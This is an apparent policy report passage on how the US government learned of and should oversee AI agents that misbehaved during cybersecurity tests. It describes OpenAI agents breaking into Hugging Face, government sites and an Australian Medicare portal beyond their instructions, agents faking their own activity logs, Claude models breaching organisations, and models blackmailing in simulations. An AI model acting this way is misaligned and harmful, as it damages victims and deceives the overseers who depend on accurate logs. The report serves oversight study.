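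The report is candid but incomplete. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, which carried Reuters' reporting, said the probing appeared to go further than OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and had told Hugging Face about Wiedermann-Moeller's findings. In another case, involving a German wiki, OpenAI confirmed its agents' part only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

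### What federal agencies did

Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed the company had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Withdrawing it would not have stopped a federal case, because prosecutors decide whether to pursue one.

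The role of other federal agencies is harder to determine. OpenAI's chapter on its initial response lists outside lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and a software supplier, but no government agency. Hugging Face's announcement refers only to "law enforcement agencies". Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's July statement (2026) mentions CISA, the NSA or CAISI, although OpenAI cited tests of one of the models by Britain's AI Security Institute. Either company could have briefed American agencies privately.

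The government's testing arrangements might well have missed the danger even if they had worked as planned. CAISI had an agreement with OpenAI, and the NSA's voluntary scheme was nearly ready, but both were designed mainly to examine models before release. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

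State laws on AI incidents probably did not require developers to report the attack. California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of incident that developers must report, and three of the four require actual harm, such as physical injury or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the attack fitted the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers.

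In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so it was unclear whether they had deceived the company. OpenAI had arguably not designed the test to provoke deception, since the test measured hacking skills. The condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the attack had hurt nobody and caused limited financial loss.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. On 26 August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the case for deception. The risk of catastrophe would still be difficult to show. OpenAI's leaders have since asked California to strengthen the law, according to Mission Local.

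A report to California could have reached the federal government, since the law, as published on CounselStack, provides for sending reports there. It also exempts reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders might never learn that a developer had filed one. Snow's statement makes a mandatory report unlikely, though OpenAI could still have briefed the state voluntarily.

After the attack, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter dated 31 July, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had not noticed the attack in real time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his own inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI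 over Hugging Face breach*. Members of Congress had also demanded key records from the company, with little success, according to Mission Local.

Consumer protection officials used stronger powers, including subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken state law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general announced an investigation, and the FTC then issued subpoenas in October.

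### Anthropic, Medicare and the US government sites

Three other cases put governments in different positions.

| Case | When the agents acted | Who told the public | What governments learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI identified its agents |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | Unclear |
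| Australian Medicare portal | June | Australia's prime minister in September | OpenAI told Canberra on 10 September |
| US government sites | Summer | OpenAI on 25 September | OpenAI warned the agencies, on dates that are unclear |

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly. Some of the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Unlike Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic's revealed the break-ins and their American source together, so intelligence agencies had no unknown intruder to identify. An agency would have had reason to look earlier only if a victim had noticed and reported an unexplained intruder. California's law did not cover these incidents either, Mission Local reported.

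In the Australian case, the American agent was the foreign one. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without permission. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The company said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. It is unclear how much of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the intrusion.

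An American company made the software, so Australian investigators had a foreign link from the start that their US counterparts lacked. The software's entry into an ally's system could embarrass Washington and damage a close relationship, but it was not a foreign threat to the United States.

The third case involved US government websites. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might break into government systems. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several federal sites during the summer. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* that agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, which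 went beyond their instructions. Other agents found developer keys for retrieving Department of Education data but gathered only public information.

Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI did not confirm this. The department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected, and the commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information.

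Unlike in the other cases, the federal government had its own evidence. An agency can examine its server logs without asking a developer's permission or relying on intelligence law. The logs record what a visitor did, but not why an AI agent did it or which other sites it visited. To find that out, investigators would need OpenAI's records of the agents' instructions and reasoning.

Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on the sites of the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and five state governments, but could not trace all of it to OpenAI. An agency looking into an unidentified visitor would have grounds to consider a foreign actor until someone found the source, much like an agency looking into the Hugging Face attack on 16 July.

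OpenAI said that it notifies organisations when it finds a possible effect on their systems, but this is company policy, and OpenAI decides what counts as an effect. OpenAI also made the most drastic response to the September disclosures by pausing training of its latest models. It said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Nobody has publicly identified a federal order that required the pause.

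### What government secrecy could hide

The FBI usually does not discuss open investigations, so its refusal to comment is weak evidence about whether it has one. The NSA may have studied the attack to protect government networks or to learn what foreign hackers could soon do. CAISI could have examined the models too, but it was no longer publishing its evaluations. The public could therefore have difficulty telling whether the government investigated thoroughly or not at all.

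Secrecy explains the gap in reporting requirements less well. The government can classify an investigation or a company's briefing, but a general duty on developers to report incidents would have to appear in published law. The public evidence is therefore much clearer about what OpenAI had to disclose than about what officials did with any information it gave them.

Even a secret investigation would have had trouble identifying the attacker quickly. OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so officials could not have found out by asking the company.

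## Should an intelligence agency do this work?

The published argument is mostly about whether intelligence agencies should lead the testing of American models, and few participants want the agencies to stay out altogether. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the National Cyber Director's office proposed an evaluation centre inside ODNI in spring 2026, and Commerce Department officials objected. They said that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard safety testing as a weapon. Trump compromised by giving the NSA a central role but leaving ODNI out.

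### Expertise and warning

Representative Himes wants the NSA to have early access because the government's "real computational brains" are there, according to Defense One. The agency's specialists break into well-defended foreign networks and protect American ones. They hold security clearances and work in buildings where they can test a model on classified attack methods. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reports that General Paul Nakasone made a similar case when he announced the center in 2023, citing the agency's unique talent and expertise.

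Skilled testers also depend less on the developer. A former official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* said that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier government tests, explaining what they expected a model to do, but that the government now felt ready to test models unaided. That would be an improvement, because testers who rely on a developer's explanation are unlikely to find a fault the developer has missed.

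A recent encryption problem shows why the NSA's knowledge matters. On 2 December 2026 the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on what the newest American models can do in cryptography. It confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies studied the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, also has cryptographers, but it would be odd to assess such discoveries without the government's main codebreaking agency.

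Defenders also worry that new AI capabilities will take the government by surprise. A president who learns from a news report that a model can break into most banks is just as badly surprised if the model is American as if it is Chinese. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) argued that the government had no reliable way to see new capabilities as they emerged and could only react to them. He called having the intelligence agencies assess models before release "directionally right".

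Intelligence analysts also have a method, called "indications and warning", for warning about events that may never happen. They decide in advance which observable signs would come before an attack, watch for those signs, and issue a warning as they accumulate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes using this method for AI systems that escape their operators' control. Analysts might, for example, watch for agents that collect passwords they do not need or tamper with their own activity logs. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly council at which technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence officials would review incidents and near misses.

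The method is sound, but most of the signs would appear first in developers' records. An intelligence agency would know how to use such evidence but would still have to ask developers for it. A civilian agency could also hire people who know the method.

None of these defenders wants the intelligence agencies to work alone. Himes said the Commerce Department should have a role, and Bailey wants a much stronger CAISI with the staff and authority to be an evaluation partner. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) thought a centre inside ODNI made "a lot of sense" because of the agencies' expertise in AI and cybersecurity. But he concluded that they should not be solely responsible for model assessment, partly because the NSA does not specialise in biological or chemical weapons.

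### Secret thresholds and results

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) makes the fullest case against the NSA's role. The order classifies the benchmark and does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. It gives the Government Accountability Office no part in the process, and Hickok expects freedom of information requests to produce nothing. Academic researchers, smaller companies and many of the people who protect power and water companies from hackers will not know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish at least some of their criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records.

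She accepts one reason for secrecy, that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Defenders of the NSA can add that an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees oversee it, and that the committees can ask for classified results. This is only a partial answer, because committee members usually cannot discuss what they learn, and few of them could tell whether a technical threshold was badly chosen.

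De Mooy offers a better answer by separating what must be secret from what can be public. She concedes that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that export rules have for decades listed public limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning any secrets.

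She would apply the same approach to AI. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so a developer could predict before training ended whether its model would be covered. The review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials cited a specific legal power to restrict it. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another part of the government. Each year the public would learn how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the reviewers failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would have to be told, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

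De Mooy also wants published criteria for choosing which outside organisations get early access. In August she counted roughly 100 such organisations, chosen by rules that were not public. A bank on the list can fix its software weeks before a competitor that is not, so the choice affects business as well as security.

Most of this would reveal nothing useful to a hacker. The public trigger is the hardest part. A limit on computing power is easy to publish, but De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay under it and then improve the model cheaply with further training. A limit based on what the model can do would be more accurate, but it might reveal more of the test. She would use the published computing limit only to decide which models to examine more closely.

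GAO has since shown that officials can test some dangers and report on them openly. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. GAO works for Congress and did not need the executive order to do this work. But it tested products that were already available, so this kind of audit cannot replace a warning before release.

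### The NSA's other interests in the models

The NSA Director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining the two jobs leaves nobody outside the government with the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

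This would probably improve the tests at modest cost. It would do less for independence. The named centres have no stake in whether Anthropic does well, but they already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they have a reason to please the department.

The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. It has been trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, according to New York Times reporting relayed by DiMolfetta. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA Director also heads U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, according to written answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that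 it intends to test and deploy the strongest models it can get.

Suppose Larkspur AI's new model finds a serious flaw in network equipment that both Chinese ministries and American hospitals use. The NSA's hackers would want time to exploit the flaw, while its defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it quickly. An agency with both interests might prefer to restrict the model to a few trusted users for longer than public safety requires. Or it might overlook a model's faults to avoid losing a supplier.

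An agency that uses a model every day will learn things about it that a visiting tester would miss. The order also does not let the NSA block a release, which limits the damage a biased judgement could do. The government has long handled a similar conflict over software flaws by having several departments decide together whether to exploit or disclose them. The order's requirement to consult CISA and the White House before designating a model may work in the same way, but outsiders cannot check whether the NSA listens to them.

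### Distrust of surveillance

The NSA's searches for Americans' names in the 1960s and 1970s still affect how people see the agency. Nakasone, who has since joined OpenAI's board, acknowledged in Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) that Americans instinctively regard government surveillance as bad, and said the NSA needs them to trust that it follows "the letter of the law". He also wanted lawmakers to think harder about how to monitor the military's use of AI.

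More recently, critics have worried about what the agency might do with the models. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models in foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Hickok notes that the order gives the government early access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people but does not mention privacy. The best reply is that testing a model for hacking ability does not involve reading anyone's messages. If an agency later uses a similar model for surveillance, surveillance law applies whether or not the agency also did the testing.

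That reply is right about the law, but people may still distrust the agency, especially abroad. Hickok doubts that foreign governments would accept the NSA's word that an American model was safe. They have reason to be wary, since the agency's other job is to spy on them. A favourable NSA assessment could hurt an American company's sales if customers suspected that the agency had asked for something in return.

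### Whether the agencies neglect the model's own conduct

Critics also say that an intelligence agency will look for enemies and hacking tools and pay too little attention to what a model does unprompted. The NSA's description of its centre, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, gives them some support, because it focuses on adopting AI securely in national security systems and the defence industry and on staying ahead of adversaries' tactics. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal law and policy institute, raised a related concern in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He thought that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

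The NSA has a good answer in the guidance on training and evaluation that it issued with CAISI and CISA on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. The actions must be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any hostile source told the agent to take them, so the definition almost exactly describes a hazard without an adversary.

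The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access their tasks require and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent goes beyond its permitted limits. If something goes wrong, they advise developers to preserve the model's weights and the test environment for investigators. They also ask developers to report incidents and near misses voluntarily to both CAISI and the NSA's centre. An intelligence agency has therefore invited American companies to report misbehaving models to it, even when the incident has no foreign connection.

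But the guidance is for developers, and it does not commit the NSA to testing whether a particular model is likely to cause such an incident. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use their existing testing programmes to guard against misalignment. It treats a capacity for scheming as a warning that a model is not reliable or governable. The agencies have a direct interest in this testing because they use the models themselves. In the simulated tests that Lawfare described, most of the 16 models showed some tendency to blackmail.

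CAISI's testing has much the same gap, because it focuses on "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The gap therefore seems to come from the government's instructions to its testers. Giving the work to civilians would not fix it unless their instructions changed too.

### Four ways to organise the work

The table compares four designs. Only the intelligence-led assessor and the split between civilian and intelligence agencies could start without a new statute, and both would then depend on developers' consent.

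| Design | Access | Expertise | Independence | Publicity | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-led assessor | Voluntary before release | Strong on hacking, weaker on biology and chemistry | Free of developers' money, but uses the models itself | Mostly secret | None while access is voluntary |
| CAISI with a statutory mandate | Voluntary, unless Congress adds powers | Broad but thinly staffed | Does not use hacking tools, but sits in a department that promotes business | Could have a duty to publish | A statute and more money |
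| Independent investigator | Compulsory, but normally after an incident | Would have to hire or borrow it | Highest | Public reports as a rule | A new agency with its own statute |
| Civilians test, intelligence agencies supply threat information | Voluntary before release | Combines both kinds | Better than the NSA alone, though the president controls both sides | Public summaries with secret details | Little to begin, a statute to make it last |

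An intelligence-led assessor could help most, and soonest, with hacking. Placing it in ODNI instead of the NSA would avoid some of the conflict of interest, because ODNI does not run hacking operations. But ODNI has fewer technical specialists, and the Senate's pending intelligence bill would tie its work more closely to foreign threats.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed expanding CAISI into a larger civilian body, "CAISI+", in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. CAISI+ would have a clear mandate to deal with large-scale risks, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate crisis response. It would need far more money than CAISI has now.

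Civilian status would not protect CAISI from political pressure, as the halt to its reports showed. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts at agencies and the influence of outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Congress could better protect CAISI by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish a summary of each evaluation.

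The model for an independent investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes and other transport accidents. The board can subpoena evidence and gets help from engineers at the companies involved, but it writes its own conclusions and publishes them. It establishes the probable cause and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, so airlines and manufacturers have less to fear from it than from a prosecutor.

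Such a board would have been useful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. With subpoena power, it could have investigated the subjects that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out, and asked the staff on duty why they let the tests continue. The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that this power matters. The Biden administration modelled it on the transport board, but it had no subpoena power and no statute of its own, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Even a board with subpoena power would investigate only after the damage was done, so it could only supplement testing before release.

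Britain already has a version of the split. Its AI Security Institute tests the models, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on the tests and tells organisations how to protect themselves. In late 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The institute had built a series of such networks in consultation with the centre. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the models had their safeguards switched off and that the test did not show they could evade a capable security team.

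The United States could copy much of this quickly, since CAISI's interagency group on testing already includes the NSA. Rosen and Covino would have the NSA's AI centre offer frontier developers the voluntary threat detection it already gives other companies, which would use its intelligence without having it judge their models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* proposes that CAISI publish a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. The split looks like the best of the four for testing before release, because it uses the NSA's knowledge of attackers while a body that does not want the hacking tools decides what to report. Its main weakness is that each agency can assume the other is watching for a particular danger, so someone would have to explicitly assign responsibility for loss of control to one of them.

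### Where the sides part

The two sides disagree less about secrecy than it seems, because Hickok and De Mooy both accept that some technical detail should be classified. They differ from the administration on whether the public should learn the outcome. The British report described what the models achieved without explaining how hackers could do the same. The American statement on cryptography disclosed that a problem existed and how serious the agencies thought it was, but did not name the affected systems. Both suggest that officials can publish a conclusion while keeping the method secret. Some findings, such as a flaw that nobody can fix quickly, will be exceptions, but they do not justify hiding every result.

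The disagreement about the main danger is more fundamental. People who mostly fear criminals and foreign spies will want testers who know how attackers work, and may learn most of what they need from a 30-day test of hacking skill. Those more worried about the model itself will want evidence about its behaviour over a long period, including during training. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an agent may make a huge mistake while booking a flight but still book the right one, and so pass a test that checks only the booking. A tester has to read every step the agent took to notice the mistake.

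Not everyone who takes the second fear seriously favours civilian control. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025), by an author who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, listed loss of control among the urgent national security risks. It argued that transparency alone could not manage these risks and that the country should treat the leading AI companies as strategic national assets.

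Nobody yet knows whether voluntary access will last. Commerce officials predicted that companies would withdraw if intelligence agencies ran the tests, but the NSA kept using Anthropic's models even while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. De Mooy argues that companies probably cooperated because they calculated that resisting would hurt them more. If she is right, access depends on the government keeping up the pressure. Agencies can also lose access for reasons unrelated to testing, as when parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 during the Commerce Department's export dispute with Anthropic.

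If developers began to refuse, Congress would have to decide who could compel them, which would be a reason to prefer a civilian body. Giving the NSA a general power to demand American companies' models and records would go against the policy that denies the CIA subpoena power. Giving CAISI or an independent board that power would resemble what Congress has already done for aircraft and medicines.
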